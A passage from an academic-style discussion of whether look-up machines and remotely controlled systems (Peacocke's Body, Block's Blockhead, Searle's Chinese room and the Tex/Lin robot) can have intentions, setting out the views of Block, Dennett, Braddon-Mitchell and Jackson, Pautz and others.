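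Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson next consider Block's example, in which the population of China takes over from the computer. Each citizen does the job of one neuron, dialling certain telephone numbers whenever certain others ring. Many people feel that such a system could not have a mind, but Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson suspect that this feeling comes only from the system's size. A microbe-sized creature travelling through a human brain would see widely spaced objects exchanging simple signals, and might wrongly conclude that the brain had no intelligence. People who picture the Body's radio link and the machinery on Mars may be making the same mistake. But this explanation applies only to a system organised like a brain, and a list of conditionals is not organised that way.

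Suppose that four Bodies take their umbrellas under the same dark sky. The first is Peacocke's, which is controlled by a list on Mars. The second is controlled by a thinking Martian, who watches a screen showing what the Body sees and moves its limbs with levers. The third is controlled by a computer on Mars that works the way a brain does, and the fourth has the same computer in its skull.

The Martian at the levers certainly has intentions. It has seen the dark sky on its screen, expects rain, and has decided to make the Body take the umbrella. But it may not care whether the Body gets wet, and may only want to fool the neighbours. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson discuss a similar case, in which distant puppeteers control a woman called Jane, whose behaviour seems normal. A behaviourist might say that Jane has a mind like ours. The two philosophers contrast behaviourism with what they call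 input–output functionalism, on which mental states are internal states that connect inputs with the right outputs, however they do it. Even on that permissive view, Jane doesn't have a mind like ours, because the states responsible for her behaviour are not internal to her.

If a radio link hardly matters, "internal" cannot just mean "under the skin". Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson suggest a better test when they explain why a machine with a list of responses in its head is not a puppet. The connection between its inputs and outputs is largely a matter of "how it is, not of how some puppeteer is". Jane fails this test because she would behave differently if her puppeteers changed their minds. Peacocke's Body passes if we count the computer as part of the system. If all the Martians died the day after they switched the computer on, the Body would still take umbrellas. "Marionette" is therefore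 a misleading name for it, although Peacocke may still be right that it has no intentions.

In another of their examples, a brain scientist inserts a probe into your brain, causing the crucial thought that lets you announce a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, a famous claim about prime numbers. The proof is either a fluke or a sign of the scientist's intelligence, not yours. Similarly, if the Body plays a brilliant game of chess under the Martian's control, the Martian is the one who is good at chess.

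Interpretationists can accept this verdict fairly easily, because the Martian makes the Body behave like a human being only for as long as it chooses to. If the Martian gets bored, the Body will stand motionless, and if the Martian sees some advantage in having the Body walk into the sea, the Body will do that. An interpreter who considers these cases will predict the Body better by attributing the intentions to the Martian. The difficult case for interpretationism is a Body that would keep behaving like a human being whatever happened on Mars. A Body controlled by a reliable computer comes much closer to that than one controlled by a Martian with its own plans.

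The Body with a brain-like computer on Mars is easier to judge. The darkening sky produces a state with the causal role of a belief that it will rain. This state combines with one that has the role of a desire to stay dry to produce a third, which sends the hand to the stand and then, if necessary, to the cupboard, and no Martian needs to know what an umbrella is. Functionalists and interpretationists can both say that the system of Body and computer intends to take the umbrella. Moving the computer into the skull would only shorten a connection. Peacocke can accept both cases, since he accepts that Dennett's distant brain can think.

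The same reasoning applies to a household robot that fetches its owner's umbrella while being controlled from a data centre hundreds of miles away. The location of the control system is no reason to say that the robot has intentions or that it lacks them. We need to know what goes on in the data centre. If a human operator is steering the robot, then the operator intends to fetch the umbrella. If software is in control, it matters whether the software has states that play the roles of belief and intention, or works more like the Martian list.

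### Who else could have the intentions

Dennett replied to Peacocke in a passage that Cameron quotes from *Intentional Systems Theory* (Dennett, 2007). If the controller on Mars runs only this Body, he thinks we were right to attribute beliefs and desires to the person in front of us, whose silicon brain is just in an unusual place. If the Martian program controls several bodies and coordinates what they do, the program is the agent, and the separate beliefs and desires that the bodies seem to have are part of its performance. Dennett adds that a program that merely houses several independent brains in one place would not be a single agent of this kind. By the same reasoning, a thousand robots with independent controllers in the same building would be a thousand candidates for having intentions, while a closely coordinated fleet might be only one.

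This is a sensible way to count agents, but Cameron points out that it doesn't answer Peacocke. Peacocke had already discussed Dennett's story and explained that the Body is different because its computer generates behaviour in another way. Calling that computer a silicon brain assumes what Peacocke denies.

The reply that the subject is the Body and the computer together has the same weakness. It would work against someone who inferred from the empty skull that there was no subject. Cameron notes that even people who think a mind requires a particular internal organisation can allow a being to think with a computer outside its body. But Peacocke's verdict already covers the Body and the computer together. Including the computer adds the record and the list to the system, but neither supplies a belief about the rain that leads to the umbrella, the window and the answer.

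Cameron says that the Body really does think, and she borrows an explanation of why people deny it from the philosopher William Child. They may be imagining that the Body consults its list, as a tourist reads aloud from a phrasebook. Someone who looks up replies in this way need not have any of the thoughts that the replies express. But the Body doesn't consult its list. The matching happens at what philosophers call the sub-personal level, like the firing of Anna's neurons, which she is not aware of when she reaches for her umbrella. The entries on the list are not the Body's beliefs, and the Body could not recite them. Cameron says it remains an open question whether such processes could underlie genuine beliefs and intentions, and that Peacocke has given no reason to think they could not.

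This removes one bad reason for agreeing with Peacocke. But his own reason was that the states in the system are not related in the right way, and he never claimed that the Body would have to be aware of them. If the Body has a belief about the rain at some higher level, that belief ought to help explain both why it closes the window and what it tells the neighbour, even though a separate entry produced each action. Cameron acknowledges that Peacocke's diagnosis raises the question of how mental states cause behaviour, but she sets that question aside. So she shows that an interpretationist can accept the Body as a thinker without any obvious mistake, but she does not refute step 3.

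She also thinks we should distrust the intuition itself, because people have wrongly denied mental capacities before, including those of other races. If we spent years with the Body, and it made us laugh, had good ideas for joint projects and took revenge for a disparaging remark, we might change our minds about it. That may be true, but Peacocke has already granted that the Body behaves just like a person, so he can expect people to warm to it and still think they would be wrong.

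Some interpretationists might agree with Peacocke for a different reason, one that doesn't require looking inside the computer. What a thought is about seems to depend partly on what the thinker has dealt with in the past. Donald Davidson used this idea to deny that a perfect replica of himself, formed by chance when lightning struck a log in a swamp, would have thoughts. If the Martians have never visited Earth, neither they nor their computer has dealt with umbrellas before the Body first reaches for one. An ordinary interpreter could find this out, so interpretationists seem entitled to use it.

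Cameron answers by changing the story so that the same kind of computer controls the Body from infancy. The Body gets rained on, learns the word "umbrella" and loses several umbrellas before it stands in the hall under a dark sky. Its history is quite normal, but the computer still matches a record against a list. Anyone who objected to the list will still object to it, so an appeal to history cannot replace a condition on how the computer works.

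Another suggestion is that the intentions belong to the Martians who compiled the conditionals, but these Martians did not intend the Body's particular actions. The Martian who decided what a human being with this history would do under this sky was not looking at the sky, had no wish to stay dry, and may have written the entry centuries earlier. Cameron makes the same point about the people who program Block's machine. When the machine exclaims at a beautiful sunrise, its programmers are not admiring one, and nothing anyone says to the machine affects them. The compilers do have a general intention that the Body should behave as a human being would, but that is not the same as intending to take an umbrella today, just as writing a phrasebook is not the same as asking the way to the station whenever a tourist reads out the question.

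Cameron thinks that if we treated the compilers and the computer as a single thinker that planned everything in advance, that thinker would be badly disjointed. The Body might sincerely tell the neighbour that it had only just thought of the umbrella, when another part of the same thinker had thought of it long before.

Byrne shows why an interpretationist should not make her verdict on the Body depend on whether thinking beings control it. She would then need to know whether the Martians think. But the Martians might be marionettes of the Venusians, and the Venusians of the Plutonians, so she could not reach a verdict about any of them without first reaching one about the next. If she were instead told which of them think, she would be starting with the kind of fact she was supposed to discover. Byrne avoids this problem by treating the puppeteers, like the distance, as a dispensable part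 of the story.

### Adding a condition on inner causes

An interpretationist can also agree with Peacocke about the Body and change the theory to fit. On the revised view, a system has the beliefs, desires and intentions that best explain its behaviour, as long as the behaviour has inner causes of the right kind. The philosopher J. Robert G. Williams worked out a view like this in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020). Pautz (2021), in *Varieties of Interpretationism about Belief and Desire*, sums up what Williams requires for a basic belief. A subject believes that it will rain if and only if:

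- the subject is in a distinct inner state, of a kind that can recur, which plays the role of a belief; and
- the interpretation that makes the subject most rational assigns to that state the content that it will rain.

Desires work in the same way. The resulting condition, which Pautz calls the inner isomorphism constraint, is that a subject's beliefs must match one-to-one with a set of inner states that lead from its experiences to its behaviour. Williams uses this condition to exclude Block's machine, which keeps its list of responses in its head, and the Body fails for the same reason. Anna can have one inner state that is her belief about the rain, and that state can affect what she does with her umbrella and her window and how she answers. The list has no such state. A brain-like computer could meet the condition whether it was on Mars or in a skull.

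Williams treats decisions separately, as part of a first layer of states that get their content without interpretation. A decision to move one's hand in a certain direction is an inner state whose biological function is to cause that movement. This account fits Anna's reach for the stand, but it doesn't obviously fit her intention to catch tomorrow's 8:15 train, which is not tied to any particular movement. To explain that intention, Williams's approach would presumably need a further inner state that lasts from when she chooses the train until she catches it, much as Bratman's does.

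Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, doubts whether Williams's view is still interpretationism. Davidson and Dennett start by interpreting agents and their behaviour. Williams assumes that human beings have a language of thought, a system of inner symbols that recur in different thoughts as words recur in different sentences. Interpretation then gives contents to these symbols, where earlier interpretationists gave contents to states of the whole person. Chalmers calls the language of thought "a vast resource", though a fair one to use, since rival theories use it too. He suspects that it turns the view into a kind of inferentialism, on which a symbol's content depends on the inferences it takes part in. He doesn't think the label matters much. But if the view relies mainly on the symbols and the relations between them, then Williams has come very close to granting step 3 of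 Peacocke's argument, and disagrees with other inner-state theorists mainly about what gives the states their content.

Pautz objects that Williams's condition is too strong. He imagines an early human who has a separate brain state for each basic belief, and a twin who has the same experiences and would behave the same way in every situation. The twin's behaviour comes from a connectionist network, a web of simple linked units, which has no separate state for each belief even when described abstractly. The twin therefore has no beliefs under Williams's condition. Yet when the twin sees a ripe tomato and reaches for it, it surely believes that something red and round is there. If your brain switched between the two designs every hour, you would notice nothing, and Pautz finds it implausible that your beliefs would keep disappearing and coming back.

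Pautz has two stranger cases. In the first, a person has no brain, and experiences directly cause the person's movements. Pautz thinks this person would still have beliefs. In the second, the inner symbols for red and green swap places throughout someone's mind for ten seconds, without changing what they experience or anything they would say or do. Williams's account seems to imply that the person's beliefs about how colours look are wildly wrong for those ten seconds, but Pautz thinks the beliefs clearly stay the same.

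The network is the most important of the three cases for judging machines. Many AI systems are networks of linked units, and a rule that requires a separate state for each belief could exclude them without further study of how they work. But none of the three cases gives much support to the view that the Body has beliefs. Pautz stipulates that his twins have the same conscious experiences as the people they resemble, and he counts experience among the facts on which belief depends. Peacocke denies that the Body has states that stand in the relations folk psychology assigns to experience. One can therefore accept that the twin with the network has beliefs and deny that the Body has any.

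A looser condition might exclude the Body and still admit the network. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson propose that what a thinker thinks at one time must depend, in rich and complex ways, on what it thought earlier. This does not require a separate state for each belief, so a network could satisfy it. The computer on Mars fails the condition because it uses its record only to select among entries that the Martians finished writing before the Body began to act.

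## Block's look-up machine: human behaviour stored inside the head

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), published two years before Peacocke's example, Ned Block imagines a computer that can keep up an hour's typed conversation with anyone by looking up every reply in a table stored inside it. Philosophers now call this machine Blockhead.

The idea goes back to 1956, when Claude Shannon and John McCarthy raised it as a difficulty for Alan Turing's test of machine thinking. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, reports that Shannon and McCarthy concluded that a definition of thinking must take account of how a machine produces its answers. Block was the first to develop the argument in detail.

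### A table for two remarks

We can see how the machine works by shrinking the conversation until the table fits on a page. Suppose Anna types only two remarks and has only two to choose from each time. The programmers write one sensible reply for every possible history, meaning everything Anna has typed so far.

| What Anna has typed so far | Stored reply |
|---|---|
| How are you getting to York tomorrow? | I'm catching the 8:15. |
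| Are you free tomorrow? | No, I'm taking the 8:15 to York. |
| How are you getting to York tomorrow? + There's no 8:15 tomorrow. | Then I'll take the 8:40. |
| How are you getting to York tomorrow? + When will you leave home? | At half past seven, so I don't miss my train. |
| Are you free tomorrow? + There's no 8:15 tomorrow. | Oh dear. It will have to be the 8:40. |
| Are you free tomorrow? + When will you leave home? | About half past seven. |

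If Anna asks how the machine is getting to York, it finds the first row and prints the reply. If she then types that there is no 8:15, it finds the row with both remarks in that order and prints that it will take the 8:40. The rows can leave out the machine's own replies, because Anna's remarks determine them. Block also describes a version that stores whole conversations, picks one at random from those that match the exchange so far, and prints its next line. To make the replies convincing, he suggests that the programmers give them all one personality, such as his Aunt Bertha's.

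The small table has six rows, two for Anna's first remark and four for her second. With 1,000 possible remarks a turn, there are 1,000 histories after one turn, a million after two and 1,000<sup>*n*</sup> after *n*. After 30 turns there are 1,000<sup>30</sup>, or 10<sup>90</sup>. The rows for shorter conversations add about 0.1 per cent to that total. The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so the table would need about ten billion rows for every atom.

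A real conversation allows far more than 1,000 possible remarks at each turn. Block mentions a rough estimate of 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations for an hour's test, assuming 100 sentences and 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful possibilities for each. McDermott, who allows longer messages, estimates a table of more than 10<sup>17,000</sup> entries.

### The definition under attack

Block argues against defining intelligence by behaviour. By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, so a machine without it would have no intentions either. On the crudest behavioural definition, a machine is intelligent if it passes Turing's test, but this makes intelligence depend on the judges. Some judges might reject an intelligent machine because its style is odd, and others are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist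 by picking out key words such as "father". His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

Before criticising the definition, Block improves it by dropping the judges and letting behaviourists assume that they can say in purely behavioural terms which replies are sensible. Intelligence then becomes the disposition to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say. We can describe such a disposition with conditionals of the form "given input *i*, the system produces output *o*". But a paralysed person and someone who has decided to play the fool both lack this disposition, although they can think.

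Block therefore replaces the disposition with a capacity, which he defines using conditionals that also mention an internal state: "given state *s* and input *i*, the system produces output *o*". The paralysed person would reply sensibly if her muscles worked, and the joker would if he wanted to, so both have the capacity. Actors also don't seem to be counterexamples to the new definition, because although people can fake pain, it is hard to see how anyone could fake intelligence perfectly in every possible conversation without being intelligent.

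Block's machine has the capacity to give sensible replies, since it gives them, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Replacing dispositions with capacities lets the definition include thinkers who don't show that they can think, but it doesn't exclude a machine that shows every sign of thinking without thinking.

Block's argument allows for thinkers that work differently from us. If we had exchanged films and journal articles with Martians for years, and then learned that they process information quite differently, he thinks it would be chauvinism to conclude that they were not intelligent. He claims only that at least one way of producing intelligent-looking behaviour is not intelligent. Philosophers still use his example this way. In a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026), a commenter used a look-up table to argue against defining general intelligence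 as the ability to do almost every cognitive task a human can do.

### Control from inside

Someone who doubts that Peacocke's Body has intentions may be reacting to its radio link, which Block's machine lacks. Block contrasts the machine with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies if an intelligent person is at the other end. That person has to hear each question before answering it, whereas nothing Anna types reaches the programmers. The machine therefore has the capacity to reply in a way that the radio does not.

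Block extends the argument from typing to everything a person does. A table can cover only finitely many inputs, but light and sound seem to vary continuously. Now suppose Martians have eyes like film cameras, which send the brain a series of grids of black and white dots. Nobody would conclude from this that they cannot think. There are only finitely many such series of any given length, so programmers could in principle list them all and store a movement for each.

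*Four Challenges to Functionalism* describes a twin who looks like a man called Jones but has a chip in his head. The chip lists what Jones would do after every possible sequence of inputs for 150 years. Interpretationists have to say that the twin has all of Jones's intentions. Because the chip is inside his head, they cannot dismiss our reluctance to agree as a reaction to the distance to Mars.

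### What the table lacks

If the twin has no mind, we should be able to say why. If determinism is true, the past settles everything Jones will do, and Jones can think, so the twin can't lack a mind just because his chip settles in advance everything he will do. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson add that a few random fluctuations in Jones's brain would not make him any more rational. They look instead at how a system's earlier states lead to its later ones.

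Believing that the Earth is flat is irrational for us only because our other beliefs and our evidence should have led us to a different belief. Similarly, suppose Anna believes that she will miss her meeting if the train is late. Her state counts as that belief partly because, when she also comes to believe that the train is late, the two together tend to make her believe that she will miss the meeting. On this view, a system thinks only if its earlier thoughts help to produce its later ones in the right way.

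Even a sundial has a simple form of this dependence. The state that lets it tell the time on Monday is a major cause of its telling the time on Tuesday, so its maker has no extra work to do. If Frankenstein made a person on Monday, that person's nature and whatever happened to him overnight would likewise determine his responses on Tuesday. But the programmers of a look-up table have to write Tuesday's responses separately.

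Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson call each set of possible inputs, with its stored outputs, a node. At any moment one node is active, meaning that the machine will search it for the next input. In the small table, the first node contains Anna's two possible opening remarks. If she asks about York, another node becomes active, containing her two possible follow-ups and the replies to them. Her remark determines which node becomes active but not what it contains, because the programmers wrote the contents before she sat down. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson compare this to a recipe for roast duck that tells the cook to turn to another recipe for the sauce but doesn't affect what that recipe says.

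### Looking for a plan in the table

The machine's replies look like those of someone with a plan. It says it is catching the 8:15, gives a suitable time for leaving home, and switches to the 8:40 when Anna tells it there is no 8:15. In Bratman's terms, it seems to have settled on an option, worked out the means and reconsidered when the plan turned out to be impossible.

Suppose a programmer changes the first reply to "I'm driving". A person who planned to drive would not care that there was no 8:15 train. But the machine would still reply "Then I'll take the 8:40", and if Anna asked when it was leaving home, it would still mention its train. To make the replies consistent, the programmer would have to rewrite every later row that the plan affects, because the rows are stored separately, like the Body's entries for the umbrella and the window.

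The programmers did the planning when they wrote the table, and none of its rows is a plan. After writing a reply in which the machine says it is catching the 8:15, a programmer asked what someone with that plan would say next and wrote that down too. The machine does not repeat any of this work during the conversation.

The best candidate for a plan is the machine's position in the table. The philosopher Michael Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that Blockhead has beliefs and desires. In his version, Blockhead's brain is a workbook of spreadsheets. Each sheet lists the possible inputs, the output for each, and the number of the sheet to open next. Pelczar thinks a system's cognitive properties depend only on how its outputs depend on its inputs, whatever the mechanism in between. He denies that Blockhead is static in any way that matters, because its present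 dispositions depend on which sheet is open, which depends on the earlier sheets and on what has happened since.

We can extend this account to intention. Blockhead would intend to catch the 8:15 whenever the open sheet gave it the dispositions of someone with that intention. It would form the intention when the first such sheet opened, keep it as long as each new sheet gave it those dispositions, and revise it when Anna's news led to a different kind of sheet.

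This position changes with events and affects what the machine does next. But the sheets on which Blockhead "intends to catch the 8:15" need not have anything in common except that they specify how a person with that intention would respond. Each sheet produces its output through its own entries, and no shared feature guides the machine towards the train. Bratman used commitment to explain why Anna's later choices fit her earlier one. Blockhead's later choices fit its earlier ones because its programmers worked out the responses in advance.

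Pelczar replies to the complaint that the table's later states exist in advance. He imagines a demon who writes down, before your birth, every way your brain might be disposed to respond at each moment of your life. The demon then takes account of your earlier states and what you are now perceiving, and puts your brain into the state described on the appropriate page. Your brain states have no power to produce one another. Pelczar says you would still have all your beliefs and desires. He notes that many early modern philosophers thought God did something similar for all causes over time.

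If Pelczar is right, it doesn't matter that someone has written down a thinker's possible states, or even that a third party moves the thinker from one to the next. But the demon is moving a whole brain, so whatever feature of Anna's brain constitutes her plan could still be there at every step from choosing the train to boarding it. Blockhead's sheets contain only inputs, outputs and sheet numbers. Pelczar can reply that having a plan never required such a feature, but then the two sides are again disagreeing about what an intention is.

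### Too big to build

Block says his argument "requires only that the machine be logically possible", in reply to the common first objection that nobody could build it. A behavioural definition is meant to specify what intelligence is, so one coherent counterexample refutes it, even if the counterexample is physically impossible. He adds that if matter were infinitely divisible, the table might fit inside a head, and the laws of human psychology could be just as they are now.

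McDermott reports that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot defend Turing by saying that he was not offering a definition of thinking. On their account, he needed to claim only that, in the actual world, any machine that does well in his test thinks. The size of the table supports this claim. No machine could store replies to every possible hour-long conversation, so no working chatbot can be a complete table of this kind, and success in a long and varied test is evidence of some other process. But interpretationism is a claim about what it is to have an intention, so Block's objection still applies to it even though Blockhead could not be built.

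Dennett once proposed adding a condition to the definition, so that a system must respond sensibly while averting an exponential explosion in the search for answers. Block objects that this already gives up behaviourism, because it places a condition on inner processing. He also thinks the condition is ambiguous. A variant of his machine might qualify if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, but if it has to avoid the explosion altogether, human beings might not qualify, since our brains may only postpone it. Pelczar doesn't see why efficiency should matter. Light bulbs would still give light if the laws of nature made them use far more energy, and he thinks an inefficient brain could still think.

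### Too strange to judge

Another objection is that we should not trust our intuitions about a machine so far from anything possible. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson reply that the verdict on Blockhead extends what we already say about familiar cases. Someone who can play chess only by asking an expert about every move does not understand the game, and someone who can find square roots only by looking them up in a table does not fully understand what a square root is. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's account of how thoughts depend on earlier thoughts also supports the verdict, so they are not relying on intuition alone.

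McDermott thinks people reach the verdict too quickly because they focus on the simple program that searches the table and neglect the table itself. In his example, cognitive scientists write a program that models a human mind, and software then automatically converts it into the table. Programmers often make software faster by computing answers in advance. McDermott argues that if we would attribute mental states to the original program, we should also attribute them to this optimised version, though it would last only as long as the test.

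This shows that a table need not be a collection of tricks. But the conversion guarantees only that the two programs give the same replies, and Block denies that the same replies guarantee the same mental states. Suppose the original program stored a plan to catch the 8:15 and consulted it whenever Anna asked about the journey. Computing every answer in advance could remove both the plan and the step of consulting it. McDermott therefore needs a further argument that the converted program still has the intention.

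### The programmers' intelligence

Block says that all the intelligence the machine exhibits belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun and put it in the table. Critics object that we could say the same of any machine that people design. Block disagrees, because an intelligent machine would presumably have mechanisms for learning and solving problems. Its intelligence would then be its own, just as ours is, even though we owe it largely to our parents.

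Block gives the example of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once. The man copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, so he appears to play brilliantly without any skill of his own. Block thinks his machine is unintelligent because its processing is elementary, not because it copies intelligent people. In a footnote, he says that a table produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, for the same reason. Crediting the programmers explains why the replies are so good, but it doesn't affect Block's point about the machine.

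### Dennett's answer to the charge of behaviourism

In the 1990s the philosophers Brian McLaughlin and John O'Leary-Hawthorne described Dennett's view as logical behaviourism and pressed him on why he did not take Blockhead seriously. Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, answers that such cases are too easy to invent. He imagines asking a biologist whether something born to a cow would be a shark if it matched one atom for atom. He thinks the biologist would, at best, take the question for a laboured joke.

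Dennett compares beliefs with magnets. We could define a magnet by what it does, which is to attract iron, or by the alignment of the atoms inside it. If physicists found something that attracted iron without this alignment, they would have a bigger problem than what to call it, because their whole theory depends on the two going together. Dennett takes a similar view of minds. He agrees that a brain full of sawdust could not have beliefs, and that a believer needs inner structure that can change as its beliefs change. But he refuses to say whether this requirement is conceptual or a law of nature, and calls it one of the "serious necessities". He says that if he met a believer that violated it, his whole theory of mind would fail.

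Dennett also denies that looking up answers is a sign of mindlessness. A navigator who takes a book of ready-made calculations to sea shows foresight. If we learned that Oscar Wilde had lain awake composing replies to questions people might ask him, we might admire him less, but the jokes would still be his. These examples show that an intelligent agent can do its thinking in advance. Wilde, however, composed his own replies and planned to use them, whereas Blockhead did neither. Dennett himself says that inspecting a look-up machine might leave us unsure who the intelligent agent was.

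He concludes that, in our world, only an intelligent, thinking agent will ever pass Turing's test, although he accepts that a giant table could logically arise without intelligent design. This is a good reason to treat a wide range of flexible behaviour as evidence of the right kind of inner organisation. But it does not show that having an intention is nothing more than behaving this way, which is the claim Blockhead challenges. Dennett avoids the counterexample by not seeking a definition that holds in every logically possible world.

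The strength of the evidence also depends on how much behaviour we have seen. A table that handles two remarks fits on a page, and Weizenbaum's secretary came to trust a program of only 200 lines.

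## Searle's room and Baker's argument: whether an intention needs a subject

Peacocke's Body and Block's machine both rely on stored lists, so anyone who denies that they have intentions can give the lists as the reason. Suppose a robot instead has one inner state that plays the role of a plan to catch the 8:15 train. Because of this state, it works out how to reach the station, turns down errands that would make it late, and tries another road if it finds the usual one closed. Some philosophers would still deny that it intends to catch the train. They think an intention must belong to a subject with a point of view, and that good organisation does not turn a mechanism into a subject.

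They may have any of these requirements in mind:

- The system must be conscious, so that there is something it is like to be that system.
- The system must have a first-person perspective, so that it can think of itself as itself and not just as the thing with a certain name.
- The system's states must be about trains, stations and so on, whatever anyone else takes them to be about.

A system could meet one requirement and fail another. A newborn baby, for example, is presumably conscious before it can think of itself as itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the example of a photograph of Alan Turing. On one view, the photograph is about Turing even if a viewer mistakes him for someone else, yet nobody thinks a photograph is conscious.

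### Searle's room

The philosopher John Searle doubted that a program's states are about anything. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese and can tell the characters apart only by their shapes. The rules tell him which characters to hand out in response to the ones he receives. He doesn't know that he is receiving stories and questions about those stories, yet his answers are as good as a native speaker's.

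Searle was responding to programs that Roger Schank and colleagues had written at Yale. Such a program could read that a man was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out of the restaurant without paying, and then answer that he did not eat it. Searle could run the program by hand without learning that the story was about a hamburger. Block objects to one kind of program, but Searle argues that no program is enough by itself for understanding, because a person could follow its rules without understanding anything. His argument would also apply to a program that made and revised plans.

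The argument bears on intention because Searle counts intentions, like beliefs, as states that are about something. If a program's symbols are about nothing, none of its states can be an intention. Suppose Anna's opponent in a chess game is a clerk in a closed room. The clerk is following a "paper machine" like the one Turing described in 1948, a chess program written out in English for a person to carry out by hand. He writes "N–KB3" and slips it under the door. He intends to follow the instructions, but he can't intend to win at chess if he doesn't know he is playing it.

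Searle later put the general argument in three premises:

1. Programs are purely formal, meaning that they operate on symbols according to their shapes.
2. Minds have contents, meaning that their states are about things.
3. Operating on symbols according to their shapes is not enough to give them content.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

Schweizer supports the third premise in *Conceptual Inversion and the Symbol Grounding Problem* by pointing out that any formal system has many interpretations. For example, suppose two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If we arrange the numbers in a magic square, the winning trios are exactly its rows, columns and diagonals, so the game has the same structure as noughts and crosses. One program could play both, and nothing in its rules would settle whether it was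 trying to reach 15 or to complete a line.

But a running program is more than a set of rules. David Chalmers parodies Searle's argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, by arguing that following a recipe is not enough to make a crumbly cake, because recipes are purely formal and nothing purely formal is enough for crumbliness. Anyone who follows the recipe uses flour and an oven. Likewise, a computer running a program is a physical system with causes and effects. If it watches a sheet of paper through a camera and draws crosses with a mechanical arm, we have some reason to say that it is trying to complete a line.

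### Derived aims

Searle distinguishes original intentionality, which mental states have in their own right, from derived intentionality, which a sentence has only because someone interprets it. The words "8:15 York" on a departure board are about a train because people use them that way, whereas Anna's belief is about the train whether or not anyone interprets it. Searle thinks a computer's states have only derived intentionality, like the words on the board. He says we describe an automatic door as "knowing" when to open because "our tools are extensions of our purposes".

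On this view, a program's apparent aims belong to the people who build or use it. The speed controller on Anna's train stores the number 100, which is a target speed only because engineers gave it that use. The aim of going at that speed is the driver's. *Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) describes a similar idea, that a machine's agency derives from its designer's even when its behaviour surprises the designer. If a chess program finds a sacrifice its programmers never imagined, the aim of winning still belongs to the programmers.

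This works less well when a machine pursues something that nobody wants. Suppose a programming error makes a delivery robot take Anna's parcels to a neighbour. When it finds the neighbour's gate locked, it goes round to the back. Its designers and users all want the parcels to reach Anna, so no purpose of theirs explains why the robot looks for another way into the wrong garden. We can learn from derived aims what the robot is for, but here it is pursuing something else. Searle could reply that it isn't literally pursuing anything and that its behaviour is only goal-directed, like the speed controller's. But then we can't explain its apparent aim as borrowed from someone.

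The distinction also doesn't exclude machines by itself. The philosopher Fred Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines don't literally add, and that we add with their help. But he thought that states get genuine content from a history of natural selection or learning, which suggests that a machine could acquire it by learning. Dennett holds that all intentionality is derived, including ours. Schweizer also denies that anyone has original intentionality. He accepts that Searle is conscious of understanding English, but thinks this explains only why Searle's thoughts seem to Searle to be about things in a special way. If Dennett or Schweizer is right, we can't use original intentionality to distinguish Anna from a machine.

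### Tex in Dallas and Lin in Kowloon

The most common reply to Searle is that the man is only part of a system, which includes the rulebook and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system, yet he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson agree that nothing in the original room understands Chinese, but their reason is that the room deals only with words. It can answer questions about books but can't respond to a book, so it doesn't grasp what the Chinese word for "book" stands for.

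They therefore connect the room to a robot by radio. The robot's eyes and ears send signals to Tex, who writes them down, looks through his book of rules and types a response that makes the robot move. The book contains a program for the mind of a Cantonese-speaking woman, so the robot talks and behaves exactly as she would. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson think there is now someone who understands Chinese, and they call her Lin. She consists of the book, the radio, the robot and parts of Tex's brain. When her body enters Kowloon, Lin may believe that she is entering it, even though Tex is in Dallas and may never have heard of the place.

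The same story applies to intentions. Suppose the robot is walking towards a ferry when its camera picks up a notice cancelling the service. Tex works through the pages at an impossible speed, and the robot turns round and heads for the underground. Tex may intend to finish the page before lunch, but he has no intentions about ferries. The Martian who moved a Body with levers knew what the Body was doing and chose its movements, while Tex doesn't know that there is a robot. If anyone intends to cross the harbour, it is Lin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly points out that Searle would not be guilty of anything if a robot smashed up Tokyo while he sat in the room innocently following its program.

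Searle agrees that the man inside "doesn't intend to move the robot's arm", but concludes that nobody does. Some of the symbols now come from a camera and others go to motors, but to the man they are just more symbols. Searle admits that if a robot behaved just like us and he knew nothing else about it, he would think it had beliefs and intentions. But if he learned that a man was producing its behaviour by following formal rules, he would regard it as a dummy.

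Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson think that if Tex memorised the book, he and Lin would be two individuals sharing a brain. They compare this to a Macintosh imitating a Windows machine. The Macintosh system can list the menus in its own windows but not those in the Windows display, although its calculations produce both. In the same way, Tex could do the calculations that produce Lin's thoughts without having access to those thoughts.

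Lin depends on Tex, and the two philosophers remark that it would be very bad news for her if he got bored or ill. But as long as Tex follows the book, his own wishes make no difference to where Lin goes. She therefore differs from Jane, their example of a puppet, whose behaviour depends on what her puppeteers choose. If Tex stopped, he would end Lin's plans without having decided what they were, much as a stroke might end Anna's.

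Searle objects that the only evidence for a second thinker is the right behaviour and a program that produces it. He adds that we can also describe a stomach as processing information, so the systems reply would make stomachs thinkers too. Functionalists can answer that a stomach has no states that combine as beliefs and desires do. The contents of Tex's book matter for the same reason. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's case for Lin depends on the book being a program for a mind. If it were a stored list of responses, they would have to deny that Lin had a mind, as they do with Block's machine.

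### A billion people and one body

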